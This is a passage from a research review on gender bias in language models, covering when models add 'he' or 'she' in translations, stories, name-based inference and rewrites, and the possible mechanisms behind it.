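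The translations correlated slightly better with stereotypes than with employment, as in the earlier studies. The stereotype ratings used to group the jobs come from a 1975 study of 129 occupations. Surprisingly, they fit the output of recent systems at least as well as current employment does, but some of the labels may no longer describe what people think.

Another reason not to apply these percentages to English rewriting is that writers of French and Greek commonly use the masculine for a person of unknown gender. A masculine noun in those languages therefore implies less strongly that the person is a man than *he* does in a modern English text. A model rewriting an English note can also leave "the secretary" unchanged, whereas a translator into French has to choose a masculine or feminine article. Models may still default to the masculine when they rewrite English, but probably not at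 the same rate.

### Guessing a writer's gender from a topic

A text can suggest a gender without mentioning a job. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models short phrases that imitated young children's writing, including spelling mistakes. One phrase was "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and its counterpart was about a Superman action figure. The phrases covered toys, colours, films, sports and personality. The researchers asked each model to imagine a potential writer and give a name, an age and a gender, so the results can't show how often a model would add a gender unasked.

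The experiment used 20 pairs of phrases and repeated each phrase ten times. Three of the pairs stated the writer's gender as a check. The researchers scored each answer 0 if it matched the stereotype, 1 if it gave the writer the opposite gender and 0.5 if it made the writer nonbinary. The average score across all ten models was about 0.15, so the models mostly followed the stereotypes. Five models departed from them more often in one direction than in the other.

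| Model | Departure on feminine phrases | Departure on masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The first three models' results fit a default to male. They gave a fair number of feminine phrases to boys but almost no masculine phrases to girls. Qwen3.6 never gave a masculine phrase to a girl. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 did the reverse. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference between the two kinds of phrase.

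The exact list of models with a significant difference is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference was no longer significant when the researchers removed the check phrases. Testing ten models also gives ten chances of a false positive, and dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten to correct for this would leave only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Small 4. Those two lean in opposite directions, so the main conclusion that a default to male in this task depends on the model still holds.

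It can also change between models from one company. In a 2024 study, three older OpenAI models assigned masculine phrases to female writers far more often than they assigned feminine phrases to male ones. The researchers attributed the imbalance to fine-tuning, the training that a developer adds after a model has learned from its main body of text. Bolzoni and Capraro later tested GPT-5.5 on the same phrases, and it treated both kinds almost identically.

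### Animals with no stated gender

The strongest recent evidence of a default to *he* in English comes from a University of Washington experiment on animal stories, described in *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026). In the prompt, a bear or another animal says in the first person that it must go somewhere, and the model continues the story for up to three sentences. Nothing in the prompt mentions gender, so the model itself added any gendered pronoun. Female characters were very rare in the resulting stories.

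The table shows how often each model gave the animal a gender and how often that gender was male, calculated from the published percentages. The last row gives the results of a survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same story.

| Author of the story | Animal given a gender | Share of those called *he* |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 15% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 28% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 90% |
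| GPT-4o | 43% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 97% |
| People | 53% | 75% |

Mistral's model left the animal's gender open more often than most models, but only 9 of its 4,200 stories were about a female animal, and all 9 were about cats. OLMo 3 left gender open even more often, but its choices between *he* and *she* were close to people's. GPT-5.1 gave the animals a gender much more often than the older GPT-4o, so newer models don't necessarily leave gender open more often.

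Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. That figure compares people's stories, which were all set at a river, with model stories in four settings. In the river stories alone, the models made 2.8% of the animals female, compared with 13.4% for people, a factor of a little under five. The models also used *he* less often than people in these stories, 31.6% compared with 39.8%. They created more neutral characters than people did, which proportionally reduced the number of female characters much more than the number of male ones.

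The survey participants were readers of *The Pudding*, an online publication that helped run the survey, and could win merchandise for taking part, so they may not represent the public. To avoid revealing the survey's purpose, the researchers told participants that it was about "predictive tendencies".

Gender stereotypes also apply to animals, so not every *he* in these stories is a default. According to UW News, an earlier survey of 300 popular children's books found that most common animals were usually male, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. Cats are therefore the best test of a default to *he*. In the river stories, the models left a cat's gender open 89% of the time, compared with 53% for people. When GPT-5.1 gave a cat a gender, it chose *he* about twice as often as *she*. It called dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice *he* in more than 77% of stories. A female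 association seems to have led the models to avoid gender, while a male association led them to write *he*.

The model called the animal *it* in 38% of all the stories and used no pronoun in another 19%. Only two stories used *they* for a single character, so the experiment is weak evidence of how readily these models would use *they* for a person.

### Stories with more women than the workforce

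Some research on invented characters seems to point the other way. In a study by Spillner that Finkley and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's stories had too many women in fields where most workers are women, and even in some fields where most workers are men. Bolzoni and Capraro cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found too many female characters across occupations in ten models and attributed this mainly to alignment, the training developers use to make a model behave as they want.

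The balance also differs between models from the same company. Giskard, an AI testing company, analysed more than 723,000 generated stories in several languages. Women made up 60% of GPT-5.4's protagonists, while men made up 60% of GPT-5 Mini's.

A model can overrepresent women relative to the workforce and still follow stereotypes. Suppose that women make up 90% of real nurses and 20% of real engineers, but 98% of the nurses and 55% of the engineers in a model's stories. The model overrepresents women in both occupations, but it still makes nurses female much more often than engineers. Training could therefore raise the overall number of women without removing the difference between occupations. Finkley and colleagues cite related work by Mickel and colleagues, which supports the view that including more women in a model's output doesn't remove the differences in how it describes women and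 men.

Differences in the task could explain the rest of the disagreement. A request for a story about an engineer leaves the character's gender to the model, and developers who want more varied characters can train it to invent more women. Stories about human occupations have also received a lot of attention from researchers and the press. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected that developers had not trained for them. When a model rewrites an existing note, however, it is supposed to describe the person already in the note. A tendency to invent female engineers might carry over to the rewrite, or the model might default to *he*.

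Results from one kind of bias test often don't predict results from another. *Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared standard tests, based on a model's next word, with tests of longer outputs such as bedtime stories and exercises for English learners. The two sets of scores were not significantly correlated, and the standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in longer texts.

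An experiment could reconcile these findings by using the same models and occupations for three tasks. Each model would invent a character with a given job, rewrite a note about a person with that job, and decide which of two people a pronoun referred to. If a model invented mostly female engineers but added *he* to notes about engineers, the difference between tasks would explain the conflict. If it produced more women in both of those tasks, but still used *she* more for nurses than for engineers, the studies that found too many women and those that found stereotypes would both be right about the same model.

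## What models infer from names

In *ProText*, models added a gender more often when a text introduced somebody by name than when it gave only an occupation. A name is often better evidence of gender than a job is, but the evidence is only the share of people with that name who are women, and that share may differ greatly between countries and generations.

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used birth records from the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta to label first names year by year. Victory was labeled male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Morley went from female to neutral and back between 2013 and 2017. Morley is probably so rare that a few births can change its label, since naming habits are unlikely to have reversed twice in four years.

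Some names are associated with different genders in different countries. Parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy but to girls in Germany, according to *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of how language researchers use names.

### From frequencies to mistakes

Suppose a model always writes *she* for people with a certain name. If 95% of them are women, the model will be wrong about at least 50 of every 1,000, and if 60% are women, at least 400. The number can be higher because some women use *they*. Knowing the percentage of women more precisely wouldn't prevent these errors, because nothing in the name distinguishes the 400 from the other 600.

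Names like Andrea, whose usual gender depends on the country, can be even harder. Suppose 98% of Italian Andreas are men, 98% of German Andreas are women, and a company employs equal numbers of both. Someone who knows each Andrea's country will choose the wrong pronoun for 20 in 1,000, while someone who sees only the name will be wrong for 500, whether they choose "he" or "she".

How often a model guesses the right pronoun from a name depends on the people in the texts it rewrites, who may differ a lot from the general population. Suppose women and men are equally numerous overall, and 60% of people with a certain name are women, which is 1.5 women for every man. In a company where 20% of the staff are women, there is one woman for every four men. If people with this name are as likely to work there as anybody else of their gender, the company will have 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375 women with the name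 for every man with the name, so only about 27% of its staff with the name will be women. The table shows how many people per 1,000 a model would get wrong by always writing *she*.

| Women among people with the name | Errors in the general population | Errors in the company |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 174 |
| 60% | 400 | 727 |

For the second name, *he* would now be the better guess, although most people with that name are women.

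Birth records have other gaps. They describe babies, while most notes and emails at work are about adults, some of whom were born in other countries. They also give the sex recorded at birth, so a trans woman counts as a boy under her birth name, whether or not she still uses it, and nonbinary people count as girls or boys. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names chose a gender-neutral one. Gender-neutral names may therefore belong to more people who use *they* than birth records suggest.

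### How accurately models predict gender

Language models are very good at inferring gender from names that are common in Western countries. In *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, Domínguez-Díaz, Goyanes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o the full names of 5,779 researchers. Over 96% of the answers matched the gender that earlier studies had found from web pages, biographies and photographs. About 61% of the names in the original collection were European, and the prompt asked for either "f" or "m", with no option for an ambiguous name. When the team asked for a numerical confidence, the answer was nearly always 0.99 and occasionally 0.75, which does little to distinguish clear names from ambiguous ones.

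Testing a model on a sample of people also gives different results from testing it on a list of names. Gautam and colleagues cite an analysis of a century of Israeli records in which about 3% of the first names belonged to 91% of the people. A sample of people therefore contains mostly common names, whereas a list that counts each name once contains many rare ones.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash infer the gender of 300 authors cited in political science journals from their names. The models agreed with a research assistant's coding for 97.0% and 98.1%, respectively, of the authors whom both the model and the assistant classified. The researchers then tested 10,000 Chinese given names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in the Latin alphabet, and deliberately included many names shared by men and women. They calculated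 the share of women with each name from data on about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies.

The models could answer "Unknown", and usually did. The table compares them with Genderize.io, a service that looks names up in a database. A label agrees with the majority if it is the more common gender for that name. But if 60% of the people with a name are women, the label "female" is right for only 60% of them, so the table also shows the expected accuracy for individuals. The last column shows the highest accuracy for individuals that each system could have achieved on the names it labelled.

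| System | Names labelled | Agreement with majority | Accuracy for individuals | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 84.2% |
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |

Haiku did better than Genderize.io because it chose easier names to label. On the 735 names both labelled, each agreed with the majority 85.4% of the time. Even with every frequency available, a system that labelled all 10,000 names would be right for an average of only 79.7% of the individuals with each name.

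Much of the difficulty in inferring gender from Chinese names comes from writing them in pinyin, which loses information that the characters carry. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, explain that different names can have the same pinyin spelling, even when one is written with characters that parents prefer for girls and another with characters they prefer for boys. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), GPT-4o-mini labelled 152 names from mainland China as male or female, and a student from there judged every label correct. That test was much smaller and used names from a published report, but it suggests that a model may guess well from a name in Chinese characters and poorly from the same name in an English email.

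Sebo and colleagues tested three services that look up gender by name, not language models, on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. The best service, NamSor, misidentified the gender of 0.4% of the European runners, 12.8% of the Asian runners and 23.3% of the Chinese runners. The researchers used the first word of each name as the given name for the Shanghai and Tokyo races, so some of the errors may come from names listed with the surname first. Another service, Gender API, misidentified 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women.

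The gaps are smaller in other languages. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Genderize.io correctly identified the gender of 95% of a sample of Persian names and 98% of English ones. In *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, the language model Gemma 2 27B was 92.8% accurate on 668 authors' names, and slightly less accurate on names of Asian heritage.

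### Names that parents give to both girls and boys

A model can label male and female names accurately and still fail to recognise neutral ones. In a study by You and colleagues, five language models labelled first names as male, female or neutral, with equal numbers of each. The researchers also trained BERT, an older and smaller model, on part of the same data. The table shows the share of names that each model labelled correctly.

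| Model | Male, US | Female, US | Neutral, US | Neutral, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 97% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 95% | 95% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 94% | 30% | 14% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 86% | 53% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 6% | 100% | 92% |
| BERT, trained on the task | 84% | 89% | 91% | 93% |

Llama 2 called almost every name neutral, so its apparent success is little evidence that it can tell neutral names from gendered ones. The other four models called too few names neutral, to varying degrees. BERT's results show that a model can learn the distinction when it has suitable examples. Adding the year of birth reduced Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on neutral US names from 30% to 7%, although it ought to help with a name like Victory.

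These models are from 2023 and 2024. The frequent "Unknown" answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may mean that newer models are less likely to guess a gender from a name, although Pipal and colleagues used different names and a different prompt. A model that answers "Unknown" in a labelling test may still add gendered pronouns when it rewrites a text. Researchers could check this by asking a model to label a set of names and then to rewrite notes about people with those names.

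### Wrong pronouns in meeting notes

Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2025), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, built a system that summarises meetings and interviewed seven Microsoft employees while they used it on transcripts of their own recent meetings. Four of them found that the summaries paired their names with the wrong pronoun. The error was more common with non-Western names.

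Part of the system turned what people said into third-person notes. For example, if Serena said "I will finish this by Friday", the note would read "Serena will finish the slides by Friday". If speakers only call themselves *I*, the name may be the only evidence of their gender. The study doesn't establish how many of the errors were guesses based on names and how many contradicted a pronoun in the transcript.

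One participant called the errors a "minor point", while others pointed them out or felt uncomfortable. When the errors involved non-Western names, people felt that the technology did not include them. One participant said the headings alone brought back much of the meeting, but complained that "the pronouns are wrong".

These readers knew their own pronouns, so they could recognise a mistake with certainty, unlike a researcher checking names against web pages. But the rate of four out of seven is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 90%. The system also used small models that Microsoft had trained for summarising, and a current assistant might make fewer errors. The study is more useful for the readers' reactions, which would probably be similar if a better model made the same mistake.

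### Is a name a fair stand-in for gender?

Gautam and colleagues object to using names as a proxy for gender because only the people themselves can confirm whether an inferred gender is correct. A researcher who hasn't asked them doesn't know the error rate, and can't assume it is the same as another group's. A rate measured on American social scientists, for instance, may be badly wrong for users in India.

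The errors are also more common for some groups than others. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey by Lockhart and others in which 19,924 scholars reported their own identities. Misclassification was 3.5 times more common for women than for men, and the best gender tool misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents, which is unavoidable if a tool can only answer male or female.

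Researchers can't solve this just by handling mixed names differently. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a tool that rates the name Miaoran as 60% female. Labelling everyone named Miaoran a woman produces a systematic error, but leaving them all out changes who is in the study. *Researcher population pyramids*, a study of scientists' careers, left out Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea because its classifier performed too poorly there. *Sports and Women's Sports* (2025), a study of how models write about Olympic sport, avoided the problem by using the gender category of each team event instead of the athletes' names.

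One reply is that readers also infer gender from names. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020) describes a strong social norm of using names to signal gender. Many parents choose a name partly for that purpose, so a model that infers gender from a name follows a convention that the writer probably knows too.

People sometimes include such guesses in the summaries they write. *A Bag of Tricks for Dialogue Summarization* (Khalifa, Ballesteros and McKeown, 2021) reproduces a chat in which somebody named Orion mourns a pet rat. No pronoun in the chat shows Orion's gender, but the human-written summary mentions "the death of her rat", while one of the models wrote that "he misses him". Another speaker, who misunderstood, had reminded Orion that "he cheated on you", so the human may have guessed from the gender of Orion's former partner rather than from the name.

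Gautam and colleagues accept research showing that a model associates the name Marius with *he*, because this is a claim about the model, not about anyone named Marius. They reject inferring real people's gender from their names alone. An experiment like *ProText* can therefore use names to test which gendered pronouns a model adds, provided that nobody treats the list of names as a record of anyone's gender. This doesn't settle whether a model may act on a likely guess about a real person.

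### How experiments choose names

Many researchers use American birth records and set a threshold for assigning a gender to a name. *Gender and racial diversity socialization in science* kept only names that could be assigned a gender with at least 95% confidence. You et al. called a name female if girls made up at least 85% of the babies, and neutral if girls and boys each made up at least 10%. A name with 87% girls meets both conditions, so it is unclear which group it belongs in.

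Other lists depend on people's ratings. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) took its name categories from a 2018 study that used such ratings, and it counts Harper as neutral, while Kotek and colleagues count Harper as female. One disputed name like this can make a model's default to *he* look weaker. Suppose a model rewrites ten texts for each of ten supposedly neutral names. For each of nine names, it adds *he* in five texts and *she* in three. For the tenth, Harper, it adds *she* in eight and *he* in none. The share of *he* among the added pronouns is 56% with Harper in the list and 62.5% without.

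The choice of names in a test can also exaggerate the male default. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), every model tested classified the male and female names correctly, but most of the "neutral" names leaned male. The researchers note that many of these names are traditionally masculine. The ambiguous names in *ProText* include Chase, Flynn and Ira, which many readers would probably take for men's names, so some of the added *he* may reflect the names themselves. Comparing each name's share of *he* with the share of men among people who have that name would help to separate the effect of the names from the default.

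Name lists for other languages need different evidence. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used twelve pairs of Japanese names, all with the surname Sato. Each given name ended in a sound and character strongly associated with one gender. Such clearly gendered names make an effect easier to detect, but the effect may be smaller for the names most people have.

American records are a poor guide to the gender of names in many other countries. In *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016), they gave the right gender for 94% of the people from the United Kingdom and 82% of those from the United States, but only 29% from Brazil, 20% from China and 4% (one person out of 27) from South Korea. An experiment that takes all its names from an American list may leave out the names on which models do worst.

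Old lists of names' usual genders can also distort results. If a model adds *he* to a note about a child named Victory, researchers using the name's 1933 label would count the pronoun as following the name's usual gender, while researchers using the 2016 label would count it as evidence that the model defaults to *he*.

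## Why a model adds he or she

A name or an occupation can make *he* or *she* more likely, but a rewrite rarely needs either pronoun. A model adds a gender only when it mentions the person again and uses a gendered word instead of one of several neutral alternatives.

### One sentence, word by word

Suppose a note says that the plumber found a leak this morning and is coming back on Thursday. Someone asks a model for a friendlier version, and so far it has written "Good news! The plumber found the leak this morning." To start the next sentence, the model computes a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows invented probabilities for how that sentence might start.

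| First word | Possible sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He | "He'll be back on Thursday" | 35% |
| The | "The plumber will be back on Thursday" | 30% |
| They | "They'll be back on Thursday" | 15% |
| She | "She'll be back on Thursday" | 2% |
| Any other word | "Thursday's visit should fix it" | 18% |

If the software picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, it adds a gender here 37% of the time. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely word, *He*. The neutral options have a combined probability of 63%, but that is divided among many wordings, and no single one is as likely as *He*.

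A word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Adding 1 to the score of *She* multiplies its odds by about 2.7, and adding 3 multiplies them by about 20, which would raise its probability from 2% to 29%. Changing "plumber" to "nurse" could have this kind of effect. The model's earlier choices also affect whether it adds a pronoun. If it had continued its first sentence with "and will be back on Thursday", it wouldn't have needed another word for the plumber.

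Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, measured the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they* in Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In one of their texts, an athlete is waiting on some steps, and the next sentence begins "It was obvious that". After neutral nouns such as *athlete*, *he* was the most likely pronoun, followed by *she* and then *they*. On average, *he* was almost nine times as likely as *they*. After feminine nouns such as *sportswoman*, *she* was the most likely, but *he* was still more likely than *they*.

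The researchers didn't measure the probability of repeating "the athlete". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest evidence on repetition. It compared only pronouns because words like *the* were sometimes more likely than a pronoun. Models also often don't mention people again. When Bartl and colleagues let models continue a text about a group for eight tokens, 36% of the 630 continuations did not refer back to the group. This was more common after neutral nouns than after gendered ones.

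### How another person's pronoun changes the choice

In one sentence used by Kumar and colleagues, a mechanic calls a customer to say that a repair is finished, and the model has to choose *he* or *she* for the mechanic. The researchers then added a sentence before it that used a pronoun for the customer.

When the text referred to the customer as *her*, all five open models became more likely to choose *she* for the mechanic. A masculine pronoun had a smaller effect in most of them. Unrelated sentences without pronouns changed the choices less in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B chose *he* and *she* about equally often when it saw the sentence alone, but the added pronoun strongly affected its choice. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the other person's pronoun affected the choice in a way that a general tendency to repeat that pronoun could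 not explain.

The grandmother's *her* in the social worker's note may have had this effect on Gemini, but Gemini was not one of the five models tested. The effect also isn't universal. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to give the second person the opposite gender. The experiment also allowed only *he* or *she*, so it doesn't show whether another person's pronoun makes a model less likely to stay neutral.

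### Why a first *she* tends to persist

Once a model has written *she*, that word is part of the text it uses to predict the next words. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 models on texts that introduced a person with a pronoun. The models mostly used the same pronoun in the next sentence, though less reliably for *she* and singular *they* than for *he*.

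Trinley and colleagues looked for the causes inside ten open models. One of their texts calls a technician *they*, then calls a customer *she*, and finally needs a pronoun for the technician. Three mechanisms would give three different answers:

- **Binding** links the technician to the pronoun the text gave, so the answer is *they*.
- **Recency** repeats the last pronoun, so the answer is *she*.
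- **Stereotype** uses the pronoun associated with the occupation, so the answer is *he*.

The researchers copied parts of a model's internal state from one text into its processing of another and checked whether the pronoun changed. They found evidence of all three mechanisms. A formula combining all three predicted the models' pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Recency and stereotype mattered most. For Qwen 2.5 7B, removing both from the formula reduced the similarity from 0.915 to 0.700. Removing binding made little difference for most models, although binding is the mechanism that gives the right answer.

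Once a model has written *she* in a rewrite about one nurse, all three mechanisms would favour using it again. The model has linked *she* to the nurse, *she* is the latest pronoun, and it fits the stereotype. If the model has called a plumber *she*, only the stereotype would favour *he*. A second person with a different pronoun makes mistakes more likely, because recency then favours the wrong pronoun.

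A model that starts with *they* can also keep using it. In Gao and Kreiss's experiments, only 1.5% of the continuations that used singular *they* later stated the person's gender. The first pronoun in a rewrite, whether *he*, *she* or *they*, may therefore determine most of the later ones.

### More mentions, more chances

A long rewrite gives a model more opportunities to write that first gendered pronoun. In an invented example, a rewrite mentions a person five times, and each mention has a 10% chance of being a gendered pronoun until one occurs. The chance that none occurs is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.59, so the chance of at least one is about 41%. For *n* mentions with a chance *p* at each, the formula is:

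chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Mentions | Chance of a gendered pronoun |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Longer rewrites should therefore add gendered pronouns more often, and so should styles that refer to people more in the third person. For example, a news story may mention a person again each time it attributes a quotation.

The real increase could be smaller. Suppose each mention also has a 10% chance of being *they*, and the model then uses *they* for the rest of the text. The chance of a gendered pronoun within five mentions is then about 34%, and it can't exceed 50% however long the text is. There could also be no increase. If one note in ten always gets a gendered pronoun at the first mention and the other nine never get one, the average is still 10%, but long rewrites have the same rate as short ones.

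No published experiment appears to have tested how length affects rewriting. The closest evidence on style comes from Kotek and colleagues, who found similar patterns in the journalistic and humorous rewrites. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the published results don't report how often each rewrite mentioned the main person.

A direct test would be to have a model rewrite the same notes in 50, 100 and 200 words and record where the first gendered pronoun appears. If rewrites that are still neutral have about the same chance of gaining one at each new mention of the person, length itself adds risk. If that chance falls sharply after the first mention or two, the risk depends mainly on which notes the model is rewriting.

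### Pronouns in the training text

The calculation takes the 10% as given. The simplest explanation for why gendered pronouns have a substantial probability is that models learned from text in which *he* and *she* are much more common than singular *they*. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of whether models use a person's stated pronouns, counted the documents that contain each pronoun in three large collections of training text.

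| Collection | *he* | *she* | *they* | *he* documents per *she* document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 769.3 million | 1.6 |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 13.5 million | 2.9 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 180.4 million | 2.4 |

A count of *they* can make the singular look more common than it is, because it includes plural uses. The first documents that the researchers retrieved used *they* as a plural. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) counted over 15 million uses of *he*, 4.8 million of *she* and 4.9 million of *they* in English Wikipedia, but the figure for *they* also includes plurals. If one in ten of those uses were singular, Wikipedia would have about 40 uses of *he* or *she* for each singular *they*. Even a count of "singular *they*" may miss some singular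 uses because, as Hartmann notes, researchers often use that term only for the generic kind.

Models may also default to *he* partly because it is more common than *she* in their training text. *ROBBIE* (2023) found more documents with *he* than with *she* in most public training collections, with a ratio of 3.78 to 1 for the technology site Hacker News. *BeanCounter* (2024) presents a collection of business filings with a similar imbalance and suggests that models trained on it may default to the masculine. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) found this default in an early language model whose training text used *he* almost four times as often as *she*. However, the same model defaulted to the less frequent form when choosing between singular and plural verbs, so frequency alone doesn't determine a model's default.

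A model can learn singular *they* even though it is rare. In *MISGENDERED*, when the prompt stated that a person's pronoun was *they*, Meta's OPT model with 350 million parameters used it correctly 21% of the time, while the version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 94% of the time. Meta trained both on largely the same text. These results don't show whether the larger model would choose *they* without being told.

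### Words that occur near *he* and *she*

The usual explanation for why models write *she* for nurses is that they learn which pronouns occur near which words. According to AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), words like *doctor* and *CEO* occur more often with masculine pronouns in training text, while *nurse* and *secretary* occur more often with feminine ones. The overall frequency of each pronoun can't explain why models write *she* for nurses.

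The research paper behind that article, *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024), measures this association with pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur close together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, g) = log [p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g))]

Here *w* is a word such as *nurse* and *g* is a pronoun. A word's score is its PMI with *she* minus its PMI with *he*. A positive score means a feminine association. If *nurse* occurs near 4 in every 1,000 uses of *she* and 1 in every 1,000 uses of *he*, its score is log 4. PMI divides by the pronoun's frequency, so *he* doesn't get a higher PMI just for being more common.

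Belem and colleagues then asked whether models would still favour one pronoun if no word in the sentence was strongly associated with either gender. They used ChatGPT to write new sentences and also took suitable ones from WinoBias and Winogender, two older tests about occupations. Each sentence had a masculine and a feminine version. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models, which included Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia, were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences.

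Most models rated *he* as more probable in "We appreciate that he's here" but *she* as more probable in a sentence about planning adventurous vacations every year. Larger models weren't consistently better. The researchers concluded that this may not be a simple effect of the training text.

But the result doesn't rule out the training text as a cause. In the Pile, which the researchers used for their word scores, *he* occurs in 2.4 times as many documents as *she*. A model that had learned only this imbalance might make *he* about 2.4 times as likely in every sentence and so fail on every one. The word scores also don't cover phrases, and "adventurous vacations" could have a feminine association even if neither word does.

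The overall imbalance can't be the only cause. Pythia 12B was trained on the Pile itself, yet it favoured *she* in more of the shortest ChatGPT sentences than it favoured *he*, by 21 percentage points. In the WinoBias sentences, *he* led by 55 points. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The study compared only *he* and *she*, so it is better evidence about how models choose between the two than about why they don't stay neutral.

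### Repetition and human ratings

Another possible reason is style, since repeating "the plumber" in every sentence reads badly. But style doesn't explain why the added pronoun is gendered, because *they* would avoid the repetition equally well.

Human ratings could strengthen the effect. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. This training would make repeated nouns less likely if raters prefer fluent text, and would make *he* and *she* more likely if some raters also take singular *they* for a mistake. Both ideas are plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence that ratings affect how often rewrites add a gender. Researchers could test this by having an open model rewrite the same notes before and after this training.

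Ratings could also have the opposite effect. Gao and Kreiss suggest, but did not test, that raters may have rewarded answers that seemed socially desirable, which would help explain why test-like prompts produced more *they*. They also point out that a model needn't be aware of a test to respond this way, because test-like text may differ from other text in its training.

### Did developers train for the old tests?

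Kotek and colleagues conjecture that developers have reduced bias mainly in the situations that older tests cover. Those tests usually contain an occupation and an explicit *he* or *she*. If models learned to handle such sentences without learning a more general rule, they would rarely change a pronoun that the input states, would add gender less often for occupations than for names, and would still add it often when the input has no gender cue. *ProText* found all three patterns.

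GPT OSS 20B's behaviour also fits this conjecture. Kumar and colleagues adapted their sentences from a descendant of Winogender, and the model was nearly even-handed on a single sentence but not after they added a second. Gao and Kreiss's results fit less neatly because their prompts were about physical attributes, so the shift towards *they* can't depend on occupations alone.

The gap between names and occupations could also exist just because names are the stronger clue to gender. Three results would count against the conjecture:

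- The gap is equally large in a model that has had no training against bias.
- Models add gender as often for occupations in the older tests as for equally stereotyped occupations that those tests leave out.
- The gap disappears when researchers match names and occupations by how strongly people associate them with a gender.

The second comparison is probably the most useful, because it could be run on commercial models whose training data is secret.

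### Neurons for gendered and neutral wording

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, May 2026) examines which parts of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B affect gendered wording. The researchers gave both models masculine, feminine and neutral sentences and selected neurons (small units whose activity changes with the text) that were clearly more active for one of the three types. Most of these neurons were in the first few layers.

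They then told the models to rewrite sentences from two sets, *InclusiveGender* and *GCGender*, in a masculine, feminine or neutral form. During each rewrite, they switched off the neurons they had selected for the other two forms, then counted the gendered and neutral words in the output. The table shows the change in the share of words of the requested kind, in percentage points, compared with the same request with no neurons switched off.

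| Model and sentences | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, *InclusiveGender* | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, *GCGender* | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, *InclusiveGender* | +0.89 | +0.33 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, *GCGender* | +0.10 | +0.76 | 0.00 |

All of the changes are below one percentage point. With 20-word sentences, the largest would add about one feminine word every five or six sentences. Two earlier methods for selecting neurons often produced larger changes, but they also changed the other kinds of words more. Human annotators saw a clearer benefit from the new method, judging on average that 97% of the outputs had the requested form, compared with 86% without it.

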